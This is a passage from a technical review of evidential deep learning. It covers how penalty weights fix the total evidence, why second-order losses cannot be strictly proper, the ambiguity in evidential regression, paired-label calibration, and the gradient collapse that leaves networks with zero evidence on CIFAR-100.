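The equivalent losses of Posterior Networks and reverse-KL Prior Networks (without their OOD term) also have this optimum. When a single observed label replaces the true probabilities, the target is the one Malinin and Gales set by hand. Shen and colleagues conclude that the justifications for these losses, such as variational inference and Bayesian updating, made little difference to what the networks learn.

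They tested this idea by training networks with a much cruder loss, the squared difference between ln α_k and the logarithm of the target. It contains no expected loss or KL divergence. On artificial data, the uncertainty maps looked much like those from the original losses, and results on images were also comparable, so most of the behaviour seems to come from the target itself.

The total strength doesn't depend on how noisy the labels are either. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, an input that always has the same label gets α = (101, 1, …, 1), and an input whose label is uniformly random gets α = (11, …, 11). Both have S = 110. Mutual information, the other common epistemic score, differs slightly, at 0.035 for the first input and 0.040 for the second.

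### Why more data does not help

In ordinary Bayesian inference, a coin has one prior, and every toss updates the same distribution. A flat prior followed by N tosses gives S = 2 + N, so uncertainty falls as N grows. An evidential loss instead applies its penalty to every training example separately. Bengs and colleagues point out that each new example therefore adds another copy of the prior, so the prior's influence never fades.

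In their simulation, the entropy of the best distribution fell steadily as they added tosses when λ was 0.1 or above. This seems to contradict the fixed target, but the simulation appears to apply the penalty once to the whole dataset, whereas the loss they analysed applies it at every toss. A single penalty would make the entropy depend on the ratio of N to λ, and the reported entropies depend almost entirely on that ratio. For the fair coin, the entropy is about 4.87 bits both for 1,000 tosses at λ = 0.1 and for 100,000 tosses at λ = 10. These results are therefore not evidence about evidential losses, though they do suggest that a single shared prior would behave properly for a coin.

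Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) explained the same behaviour statistically in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. They proved that this kind of training is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a model where every training example has its own unknown class probabilities. Only one label informs each set of probabilities, and the loss counts that label as ν observations. Ten thousand similar photographs of dogs would therefore have ten thousand separate sets of probabilities, with one label each. The network can still learn from all the photographs what a dog looks like, but no quantity in the model records how many there were.

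They also derived the optimum for a finite training set, while Shen's formula applies to unlimited data. If the network fits every example perfectly, it outputs ν units of evidence for the given label and none for any other class, so vacuity is again K / (K + ν) at every training point.

The two results differ for ambiguous inputs. For the smudged shape from the previous section, with ν = 100, the optimum with unlimited data is (51, 51, 1). A network that has memorised one such shape with label 1 outputs (101, 1, 1), a confident prediction that may well be wrong for the next similar shape. Both outputs have S = 103 and a vacuity of about 0.03, so vacuity cannot be used to detect that the network has memorised a noisy label.

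Bengs and colleagues mention a possible fix, making λ smaller as the dataset grows, but object that the uncertainty would still come from outside the learner. For instance, setting λ = 1/N gives S = K + N for every input, so a rare breed with five photographs would get the same total evidence as a common one with five thousand.

### One setting produces all three kinds of collapse

The formula S = K + ν lets us see the effect of a given λ. The table shows the optimum for ten classes and an input whose label is always the same, so the input's true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The last column gives the aleatoric uncertainty predicted by the Dirichlet, measured as its expected entropy, which can be at most 2.30.

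| λ | ν | S | Vacuity | Top probability | Reported aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10,010 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 110 | 0.091 | 0.918 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 1.93 |

At λ = 0.0001 the model has collapsed to certainty, with a vacuity of 0.001 for every familiar input. At 0.01 and 0.1 it has constant uncertainty at a visible level. At λ = 1 it has collapsed to ignorance: the vacuity is 0.91, and the top probability is only 2/11 for a label that is never wrong. These are three ranges of one setting, with no sharp boundary between them. (Networks can also collapse to ignorance because training gets stuck, which is a separate mechanism that a later section covers.)

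Minimising a penalised loss never produces complete certainty. Bengs and colleagues had claimed it could, in a theorem stating that a point mass remains optimal when λ is small enough. Shen and colleagues found an error in the proof, which treats the differential entropy of a point mass as 0 when it is minus infinity. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which falls without limit as w shrinks towards zero. A point mass would therefore incur an infinite penalty at any λ above zero, so the theorem fails.

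The same error affects a companion theorem, which states that some spread remains even with unlimited data if λ is too large. Correcting the error strengthens the theorem, which then holds for every λ above zero. The argument about unpenalised losses does not use entropy, so the error does not affect it.

λ = 1 is arguably the most principled choice, because one label then counts as one observation, exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. A vacuity of 0.91 is reasonable for someone who has seen a single labelled image and knows nothing else. It is a poor description of a network trained on thousands of similar images. Smaller values of λ compensate by counting each label many times, but they do so equally for common and rare kinds of input.

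The effect of λ also depends on the number of classes. At λ = 0.01, vacuity is 0.09 with ten classes, 0.5 with a hundred and 0.91 with a thousand. A weight that produces fairly confident predictions on CIFAR-10 would, at the optimum, produce almost completely uncertain ones on ImageNet. Researchers who reuse a weight on a dataset with a different number of classes therefore change the reported uncertainty, perhaps unintentionally.

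The penalty pulls the predicted probabilities towards 1/K but leaves the classes in the same order, so a network at the optimum makes the same predictions, with the same accuracy, for any finite λ. However, the penalty makes calibration worse. In the last row of the table, the network has 100% accuracy but 18% confidence.

The final column casts doubt on the claim that evidential networks separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the data, so it should not depend on how the network is trained. Yet the reported value rises from 0.01 to 1.93, as high as for a flat Dirichlet. Shen and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks, where the reported aleatoric uncertainty changed as they varied λ, on both real data and artificial clusters of points.

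### Testing the prediction with growing training sets

All of this applies to a perfect optimum, which real training never quite reaches, so Shen and colleagues trained several evidential networks on samples of increasing size. They measured each trained network's accuracy on a held-out test set and the average mutual information of its predictions. If the networks' epistemic uncertainty reflected what they had learned, it should have fallen as accuracy rose.

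Accuracy rose, but mutual information stayed almost flat and never approached zero. The same happened on two-dimensional artificial data drawn from three Gaussian clusters. The test could show a decline, because a network trained to imitate many separately trained networks (an approach covered with the remedies) did become less uncertain as the training set grew.

This is good evidence that the theory describes real networks, at least on average, but weaker evidence that it holds for individual inputs. Two networks can have the same average mutual information even if one gives every test image the same value and the other's values vary widely between images. The experiment shows that more data did not lower average uncertainty, but the theory makes a stronger prediction, that total strength is equal for every familiar input.

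Carlotti and colleagues also report checking their version of the result in a controlled toy setting. They describe the loss they analysed as Sensoy's, but Sensoy's own loss behaves differently. The one they analysed combines the expected log loss with a penalty on the whole Dirichlet, as in Belief Matching.

### Losses that the formula does not cover

Shen and colleagues extended their theorem to squared error with a penalty on the whole Dirichlet. The optimum is again a fixed target that depends on λ and the true label probabilities, but it has no simple formula. In the previous section's three-class example, the best evidence for a clear image likewise depended on λ and not on the number of images.

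Sensoy's actual penalty leaves out the evidence for the correct class, so the theorem does not apply to it. The coin is simple enough to work out directly. With the penalty at full weight and unlimited tosses, the loss is lowest at these values:

| Share of heads | Vacuity at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.89 |

When Sensoy's loss is fully minimised, vacuity varies with how noisy the labels are, not with how much data has been seen, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. After a million tosses of a fair coin, there is almost nothing left to learn about the coin, yet the loss is lowest at a vacuity of 0.89. For a coin that always lands heads, the loss keeps falling as vacuity approaches zero, even if the coin has been tossed only a few times.

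Another variant, Fisher-EDL, weights the squared error by a quantity that depends on the network's output. A term that was constant in the proof now changes during training, so that step of the proof fails. Shen and colleagues expect Fisher-EDL to train the network toward some other arbitrary target, but they did not prove this.

For regression, the theorem covers networks trained with an expected log loss plus a KL penalty. Their normal-inverse-gamma distribution also has a fixed target. The theorem does not cover Deep Evidential Regression because it uses a plug-in likelihood and a different penalty.

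### What the theorems assume

The results for penalised losses assume that the network is flexible enough to output the ideal Dirichlet at every input and that training finds the global minimum. In practice, a network can't change its output arbitrarily between two nearly identical images, and training often stops early, so S will vary somewhat from one familiar input to another. The theorems show that any departure from S = K + ν increases the loss, but they don't rule out that some of this variation carries useful information.

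An analysis by Jürgens and colleagues suggests that λ still has considerable control over uncertainty even in a less flexible network. They showed that minimising a penalised loss is equivalent to minimising the unpenalised loss under a constraint on the total penalty, summed over all training inputs. They call this constraint an "uncertainty budget", although with a flat prior it sets a lower limit on total uncertainty. λ determines the total, which the network can divide unequally between inputs.

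The largest gap is for OOD inputs, where S could be K + ν, or far lower, or higher, without affecting the loss. A network with the same vacuity for every familiar input could still detect OOD inputs very well if its evidence happened to drop on them. Later experiments show that λ can affect how well this works.

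## Can any loss teach a network how much it does not know?

Any loss that scores a prediction against a single label can reward the right average class probabilities, but not a faithful report of how uncertain those probabilities are. Unlike the failures in the previous section, which belong to particular losses, this limitation applies to every loss of this kind. Using several labels for the same input removes part of it, but only for inputs like the training data.

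### Labels are not samples of ignorance

In their 2022 paper, Bengs and colleagues distinguish three levels: the label, the class probabilities, and the second-order distribution over those probabilities. Labels are samples from the class probabilities, so enough labels reveal those probabilities. Learning a second-order distribution, such as a Dirichlet, in the same way would require samples from it, which are whole probability vectors. For one photograph, the training set would have to list vectors such as (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2). No such list can exist, because the photograph has one fixed vector of class probabilities and the uncertainty about that vector is the learner's.

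How uncertain a network should be depends on the assumptions built into it. A coin can be tossed many times, but a typical training photograph has only one label, so estimating its class probabilities requires assuming that similar photographs have similar probabilities. A more flexible network builds in weaker assumptions and should be less certain after training on the same data. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning this uncertainty has to be Bayesian, meaning that it needs a prior, and the prior affects how much uncertainty remains.

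### What a loss can reward

With a good loss for ordinary probabilities, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. Under the log loss, forecasting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.61, and exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.76. Under the absolute error, the forecaster does better by exaggerating, since moving the forecast from 0.7 to 1 lowers the expected loss from 0.42 to 0.30.

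A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, whatever those are. It is *strictly* proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. The log loss and squared error are strictly proper. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the zero-one loss, which only counts wrong guesses, as an example of a loss that is proper but not strictly proper. For the 70% coin, every forecast above 0.5 leads to the same guess and the same expected loss of 0.3.

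Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the definition to second-order predictions. The forecaster now has a belief Q, which is a distribution over the coin's possible probabilities of heads, and reports a distribution R. The loss L(R, y) compares the report with the outcome y of one toss. To find the expected loss, draw a probability p from Q, draw an outcome from p, and average:

expected loss of R = E over p from Q [ p · L(R, heads) + (1 − p) · L(R, tails) ]

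The loss is proper if reporting R = Q always minimises this average, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

A short argument rules out the strict version. L(R, heads) and L(R, tails) do not depend on p, so the average depends on Q only through the mean of p. Compare two forecasters. One is certain that the coin is fair. The other knows that it has either two heads or two tails, and considers the two equally likely. Both expect heads with probability 0.5, so any report has the same expected loss for both of them:

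½ · L(R, heads) + ½ · L(R, tails)

The same reports are therefore best for both forecasters, so no loss can make each do strictly best by reporting their own belief. This holds for any loss with finite values, even with more than two classes, because the expected loss still depends only on the mean probabilities.

### The theorem of Bengs and colleagues

Bengs and colleagues tried to rule out proper second-order losses as well as strictly proper ones. Their theorem for classification covers two groups of losses.

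With two classes, the second group's conditions imply that some report A has a lower loss than another report B whichever label occurs. A forecaster who believes B would then get a lower loss by reporting A, so the loss is not proper. The unpenalised expected squared error is an example because, as the previous section showed, reporting certainty at the mean has a lower loss than reporting any spread around it, whichever label occurs.

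In the first group, the loss for a label falls exactly when the mean predicted probability of that label rises, and it changes almost continuously with the report. The idea of the proof is that a forecaster who gives a class a very small probability, below a threshold that depends on the losses, would do better by reporting zero. The proof assumes that some belief falls below its own threshold.

That step fails for the squared error of the mean prediction. If the forecaster gives the class a probability m, the threshold is m/2, and m is never below m/2. This loss belongs to the first group, yet it is proper, because an honest report has the lowest expected loss, tied with every other report that has the same mean. The theorem is therefore too strong as stated for two classes. But the exception doesn't help measure epistemic uncertainty, because this loss ignores the width of the distribution.

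Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their two groups are "not entirely exhaustive" and write only that there "seems" to be no suitable loss. The argument from the mean settles the question for strictly proper losses. Bengs and colleagues also proved a similar theorem for regression and showed that the loss of Amini and colleagues meets its conditions. Under this loss, a forecaster who is certain of the mean would have to report infinite evidence, which makes the penalty on evidence infinite unless the prediction is exactly right.

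The loss alone cannot give a network useful uncertainty, but the network can still get it from another source, such as a prior or an estimate of how common similar inputs were in training.

### Some losses leave the uncertainty undetermined

Evidential regression has a second problem, which is that very different uncertainties can fit the data equally well. Amini and colleagues' likelihood is a Student-t distribution with centre μ₀, 2α degrees of freedom and a squared scale of

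β(1 + κ) / (κα)

For a given α, the parameters β and κ affect the likelihood only through β(1 + κ)/κ. All the rows below have α = 2 and β(1 + κ)/κ = 2, so they give the same prediction for y.

| κ | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The total variance is 2 in every row. The data can determine the total but not how to divide it between the two kinds of uncertainty.

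Amini and colleagues' penalty, λ · |y − μ₀| · (2κ + α), does favour some rows over others, but without using information about what the network has learned. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that moving κ towards zero while adjusting β to keep the fit the same always lowers the loss. Fully minimising the loss would therefore label nearly all the variance epistemic wherever predictions have some error, even if the variance came from noise in the data.

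Yet the method often gives sensible results. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues repeated Amini and colleagues' x³ experiment with 50 networks and tracked the parameters. The penalty lowers κ at a rate proportional to the current error, so κ falls fastest where the network is slowest to fit the data. This effect weakens as the fit improves, so errors in the first few epochs largely determine the final κ. The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each region.

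This may partly explain why uncertainty rises outside the training range. The values of x³ are largest at the ends of the range, so early errors are probably largest there too, and the network may simply extend the low κ outwards. If so, the example is weaker evidence that the method recognises unfamiliar inputs in general.

The useful signal also depends on training reaching the minimum slowly. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to simpler likelihoods, κ quickly fell to almost exactly zero, even with a very small λ. In the Student-t version, the interaction between κ, α and β delays this drop.

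The aleatoric estimate was also wrong. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the networks' estimate peaked at about 0.7. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues proposed using it as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√κ as the epistemic uncertainty. Comparing the old and new definitions on a harder task, estimating depth from indoor photographs, showed that the original "epistemic" uncertainty was almost the same as the Student-t width. An ordinary network that predicted a mean and a standard deviation behaved similarly. With longer training, its standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating familiar images from OOD ones.

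Meinert and colleagues call evidential regression a heuristic and say only relative changes in its epistemic uncertainty are meaningful. They could not fix the underlying problem.

Removing the ambiguity would not be enough either. Jürgens and colleagues examined networks that predict counts, such as the number of calls in an hour. These networks output a Gamma distribution over the average rate. Each Gamma distribution gives a different prediction for the count, so the data determine its parameters, but its width then reflects how irregular the counts are. If calls vary more than they would at a constant rate, the best-fitting Gamma distribution stays wide however much data the network is trained on.

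### A comparison with retrained networks

If no dataset contains the right epistemic uncertainty, methods must be tested against some other standard. For this, Jürgens and colleagues proposed repeatedly drawing a new training set of the same size, training an ordinary network on it, and recording its predicted probability for an input x. These predictions form a *reference distribution* at x, which is wide if the prediction depends heavily on which examples are in the training set.

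For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the reference distribution of the share of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.046 across samples of 100 tosses and 0.014 across samples of 1,000. With λ = 0.01, the optimal Dirichlet from the previous section has a standard deviation of about 0.045 in both cases, which matches the reference at 100 tosses but is about three times too wide at 1,000.

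Jürgens and colleagues made the comparison for networks on the same yes-or-no problem they used to study convergence. The training inputs x lay between 0 and 0.5, and the true probability of "yes" was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). To estimate the reference distribution, they resampled the training data 100 times, using training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. They trained evidential networks with the same hidden layers and compared them with the reference distribution for x between 0 and 1, so half of the test range lay outside the training data.

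Without a penalty, the expected log loss produced distributions far narrower than the reference. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. The plug-in loss gave wider distributions in the run shown, but these again varied greatly between runs.

They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, the distance between certainty at 0.7 and an even split between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.1. Across six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, the distances remained relatively high both inside and outside the training range, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made little difference to the pattern.

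The "uncertainty budget" from the previous section suggests why tuning λ is not enough. The budget fixes only the total uncertainty, whereas the reference distribution's width at each input depends on the nearby data. A λ that gives the right total can still give the wrong width at almost every input.

The accompanying theorem shows only that, for any data source, the evidential distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input. The proof uses a λ so small that the allowed uncertainty is too low. Another λ might still work, so the evidence against tuning λ comes mainly from the simulations.

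### Other standards, and what detection needs

One reply is that the reference distribution is only one possible standard. Jürgens and colleagues agree that it isn't a ground truth, because it depends on the network, the loss and the training algorithm. A Bayesian would instead compare the prediction with a posterior distribution, which depends on a prior.

The reference distribution also misses some errors. It measures how much predictions vary between training sets, so it is narrow if every retrained network makes the same mistake. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) show a similar failure in ensembles in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They trained several networks on a large artificial dataset with a rapidly varying region that the networks could not fit. The networks agreed there, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was low even though its predictions were wrong.

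This reply weakens the retraining test but not the argument from the mean, which does not use a reference distribution. It also does not justify a distribution that is as wide after 10,000 tosses as after 100, because by any reasonable standard, uncertainty about a coin should fall as the tosses accumulate.

Another reply is that OOD detection only requires ranking inputs correctly by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues suggest this is why evidential networks do well in many detection tests, and speculate that the networks' scores act as estimates of how densely the training data cover a region of feature space. Meinert and colleagues similarly argue that a heuristic is valuable if high uncertainty is used only to hand the decision to a person.

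This answers the complaint that the numbers have no absolute meaning. It also handles the ambiguity in regression, as long as the ambiguity does not change the ranking. But it doesn't explain why the ranking should be right, since the losses do not directly control uncertainty on OOD inputs. Researchers therefore have to test the ranking case by case.

The choice of uncertainty score matters too. Hofman and colleagues excluded evidential networks because of the criticisms above and compared scores computed from Bayesian-style second-order distributions. Mutual information worked best for OOD detection, while an epistemic score based on the zero-one loss worked best for active learning (choosing which examples to label next).

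### Several labels for the same input

The most direct reply is to collect the missing information. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. Suppose the model outputs 50% for a large group of scans that it cannot tell apart. Every scan in the group might be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not. With one label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases.

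Suppose two doctors independently label each scan. They disagree half the time if every scan is ambiguous, and never if every scan is clear. The share of scans that both doctors label "cast" is the average of p², where p is a scan's true probability of that label. Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p within the group.

| Scans that the model cannot tell apart | Average p | Both labels "cast" | Variance of p |
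|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half at 30%, half at 70% | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Half at 0%, half at 100% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

This variance measures epistemic uncertainty, because a model that could tell the scans apart would remove it. Johnson and colleagues estimate it by training a network to predict pairs of labels with the ordinary log loss. They proved that a network is calibrated on pairs exactly when its implied averages and variances are correct for each group of inputs that it treats alike. An equivalent test is to give the network one label before it predicts the other. If this changes the prediction, the network had not already learned the true probabilities.

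The argument from the mean does not apply to pairs of outcomes, because the expected loss on a pair depends on the average of p² as well as the average of p. Two tosses of the same coin can therefore distinguish the two forecasters from earlier, since the one with the fair coin expects the results to differ half the time and the other expects them always to match.

Johnson and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, which has more than 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The network had to predict the share of people who would choose each class. The task allows a rare direct check, because the predicted variance should match the average squared error of the predicted shares. In a harder version, they scrambled the centre of each image and added extra classes.

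| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its predicted variance did not change. Pair prediction's estimate followed the increase closely. The evidential network underestimated its error by a factor of eight on the standard task, partly because its predictions were poor (88.5% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for pair prediction). All the methods were trained on the same labels, but all except pair prediction treated the two labels for an image as separate examples.

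Two labels per input determine only the average and variance of p. That is enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty if both are measured with squared error, but recovering the whole distribution can take many more labels. Ahdritz and colleagues extended the method to k labels per input, which for two classes determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k. Their general bound on the remaining error is K/(2√k) for K classes, which is still 0.5 for ten classes and 100 labels per input.

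A separate set of inputs, each with several labels, can also be enough to correct an existing classifier. The method groups inputs that receive the same prediction and records how often each combination of labels occurs in each group. Ten labels per input can form only 11 combinations with two classes, but 92,378 with ten classes.

Repeated labels are practical when several people can judge the same image, or when a large model supplies the labels for a smaller one. They are impossible for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a particular patient recovers. On small datasets, Johnson and colleagues' networks sometimes overfitted and produced impossible negative variances, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them.

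For OOD detection, the larger limitation is that calibration holds only on average over inputs from the training distribution. Extra labels on familiar images give no direct information about an unfamiliar one. Johnson and colleagues, for example, trained a small language model to answer questions about the digits of π and computed a confidence score that cannot exceed 1 if the model is calibrated. In rare cases the score reached about 10,000 or more, usually when the model had generated a malformed answer unlike any in its training data.

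## When does training leave a network unsure about every input?

A large enough penalty weight can make a vacuity near 1 the best solution, as an earlier section showed. But training can also stall at a point where the network outputs almost no evidence for any input, even though much better solutions exist. This happens because the activation function that turns raw outputs into evidence is nearly flat where evidence is low. An example with no evidence for any class therefore has almost no effect on the network's weights, however clear its label is.

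### Why an example with no evidence teaches nothing

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. In an evidential network, the gradient with respect to a raw output z_k has two factors:

∂L/∂z_k = ∂L/∂e_k × ∂e_k/∂z_k

The first factor is the effect of the evidence e_k on the loss, and the second is the slope of the activation function. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, proved that this slope vanishes as evidence approaches zero, for ReLU, softplus and the exponential. The first factor does not compensate for this under Sensoy's squared error or either of the log losses.

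The table shows the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's raw output when there are ten classes and every raw output is −5. The evidential rows use the plug-in log loss, ln S − ln α_c. A negative gradient means raising that output would lower the loss.

| Output layer | Evidence per class | Slope of the activation | Gradient for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
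| Softplus | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | −0.006 |
| Exponential | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | −0.006 |
| Ordinary softmax | – | – | −0.9 |

An ordinary classifier's gradient for logit k is p_k − y_k, the predicted probability minus the label. With ten equal logits, the gradient for the correct class is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, whether the logits are 5 or −5. At −5, this is about 150 times as large as the gradient under softplus or the exponential.

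Strictly, only ReLU completely stops the network from learning from such an example. The other two functions still have some slope at any finite output, but at −10 the gradient is only about −0.00004. Because all examples share the same weights, learning from others can sometimes move a stuck example's outputs out of the flat region. With ReLU, this is impossible once every training example is stuck.

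Sensoy's KL penalty does not help, because it can only reduce evidence and its gradient passes through the same activation function. The theorem implies that once the penalty has removed a training example's evidence, that evidence will tend to stay at zero. Leaky ReLU, a standard fix for stuck ReLU units, lets some signal through for negative inputs, but Pandey and Yu rule it out because it would produce negative evidence.

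They recommend the exponential instead. At any raw output z, its slope is 1 + exp(z) times that of softplus. This factor is 2 at z = 0 but only 1.007 at z = −5, so the exponential hardly helps an example that is deep in the flat region. It helps far more when a network has strong evidence for the wrong class. With ten classes and 1,000 units of evidence for one wrong class, the gradient of the log loss for that class is 0.001 under ReLU or softplus and 0.99 under the exponential.

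### Four digits and a hundred classes

Pandey and Yu first demonstrated the problem by training a small image network on four MNIST digits, using ReLU evidence, Sensoy's squared error and no KL penalty. Within a few iterations the network classified two of the digits correctly. Its evidence for the other two fell to zero and was still zero after 100 iterations, leaving training accuracy at 50%. The same network with a softmax output soon reached 100%.

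On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger network with the same loss and activation reached about 36% test accuracy, compared with 75.7% for softmax. On CIFAR-10, the same combination matched softmax at 95.4%. The next table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy for different choices, where λ is the weight that the KL penalty reaches after ten epochs. The last column gives accuracy with Pandey and Yu's correction, explained below.

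| Loss | λ | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 35.8% | 20.5% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 75.4% |
| Plug-in log loss | 0 | 56.7% | 73.9% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Plug-in log loss | 0.1 | 20.3% | 75.7% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Plug-in log loss | 1 | 1.0% | 37.6% | 2.6% | 68.6% |

Guessing would achieve an accuracy of 1%. The 36% result is therefore specific to one combination of loss and activation. The exponential activation fixes it when there is no penalty, but can fail as badly as ReLU when there is one.

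Pandey and Yu also counted how many of the 50,000 training images ended up with a vacuity of at least 0.99 in the setting of the last row. They found 50,000 for ReLU, 48,318 for the exponential and 29,483 for softplus. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that the exponential has the smallest zero-evidence region and trains best. One possible explanation is that the exponential also strengthens the penalty's gradient when wrong classes have a lot of evidence, so the penalty drives evidence down faster.

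The stuck images do not seem unusual. In a two-dimensional plot of a ReLU model's features for 500 random training images, the images with zero evidence were scattered among the rest.

Removing the penalty altogether can leave a network too certain, even when it is wrong. The extended version of this work, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, tested a CIFAR-100 network on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Without a penalty, accuracy fell as the changes grew stronger, but vacuity stayed low. In a face-restoration network that chose among 1,024 stored image codes, vacuity without a penalty stayed between about 0.0015 and 0.005, so the network was almost completely certain throughout. A stronger penalty made vacuity more informative in both cases, but too strong a penalty reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100.

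### A term that restores the gradient

Pandey and Yu's correction adds a reward for evidence for the correct class, which is strongest when the network has no evidence at all. In the extended version, the added term is:

L_cor = −(K/S) · z_c if z_c < 0, and 0 otherwise

Here z_c is the raw output for the correct class. Training treats the vacuity K/S as a fixed weight, so the term's gradient is −K/S. In the earlier example, with ten raw outputs of −5, this is −0.993, slightly stronger than softmax's −0.9. With the exponential activation, the original version, −(K/S) · ln e_c, is the same formula without the cut-off at zero, so it keeps increasing the evidence after the example has left the flat region, though more weakly as vacuity falls.

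The extended version also introduces an activation function that equals exp(z) for negative outputs and z + 1 for positive ones. It has the exponential's slope at low evidence but grows only linearly at high evidence.

The correction helps most when the penalty is too strong. With the log loss and λ = 1, it raised accuracy from 2.6% to 68.6% and cut the number of images with a vacuity of at least 0.99 from 48,318 to 30. But the network was still highly uncertain about many images, with about a third having a vacuity above 0.9.

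The correction improves accuracy only slightly when the penalty is well chosen. In the extended experiments, which used the log loss and averaged three runs, it raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.6% to 76.1% with softplus and from 75.8% to 76.0% with the exponential. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raised the exponential's accuracy from 90.0% to 90.6%. Replacing ReLU matters much more than adding the correction, since ReLU reached only 55.5% on CIFAR-100 and 33.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. The correction helped far more when there was very little training data, raising the exponential's accuracy from 49% to 77% with five labelled images for each of 100 classes and λ = 1.

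### Why many classes make it worse

The 1 in α_k = e_k + 1 adds up when there are many classes. If all the evidence e is for the correct class, that class has probability (e + 1)/(e + K). Reaching a probability of 0.9 takes e = 9K − 10:

| Classes | Evidence needed | Raw output, ReLU or softplus | Raw output, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 890 | 890 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 8,990 | 8,990 | 9.1 |

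*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* gives a similar example. If a network outputs 100 units of evidence for one of 100 classes and none for the others, it gives that class a probability of only about 0.5.

With squared error, the training signal for an example with no evidence also weakens as the number of classes grows. A small increase in evidence for the correct class lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.19 per unit with ten classes but only 0.02 with a hundred. For the plug-in log loss, the rates are 0.9 and 0.99. The activation function shrinks these rates further, which may be why ReLU with squared error worked on CIFAR-10 but failed on CIFAR-100.

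Squared error also can't exceed 2, while the KL penalty has no upper limit. Pandey and Yu suggest that the penalty can therefore easily dominate the total loss. This fits the CIFAR-100 results, where a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to ruin training with squared error.

### Relaxing the added 1, the variance term and the penalty

*R-EDL* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) replaces the added 1 with an adjustable constant, here called b, so that α_k = e_k + b. The evidence needed for a probability of 0.9 is then b(9K − 10). With b = 0.1, it drops to 8 for ten classes and 89 for a hundred.

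They also removed the variance term from Sensoy's loss, because that term always rewards more evidence for the correct class, but kept the KL penalty. The remaining plug-in loss sets no upper limit on that evidence either.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.1% at b = 0.01, about 90% from 0.06 to 0.5, 88.5% at b = 1 and 86.4% at b = 1.5. Each change also improved detection of SVHN house numbers, measured by AUPR with familiar images as the positive class. Sensoy's method scored 79.1. Removing only the variance term raised the score to 83.2, changing only the constant raised it to 84.0, and doing both raised it to 85.0.

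The follow-up method, Re-EDL, also drops the KL penalty. Its inventors argue that the penalty works against common sense, because a badly written 3 may well deserve some evidence for being an 8. Their ablation on CIFAR-10 averaged AUPR over six OOD datasets:

| Change to Sensoy's method | Mean AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3 |
| Adjustable constant only | 83.8 |
| No variance term only | 82.4 |
| No KL penalty only | 84.5 |
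| No variance term or KL penalty | 85.1 |
| All three changes | 85.5 |

Removing the penalty had the largest effect of any single change, while removing only the variance term had almost none. With both removed, adjusting the constant added 0.3, less than the typical variation between runs. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so this is a weak test of an argument about large numbers of classes.

The gains in the first paper were probably inflated too. Sensoy's method scored 79.1 on SVHN in that paper, but 82.3 when the group reproduced it for the follow-up.

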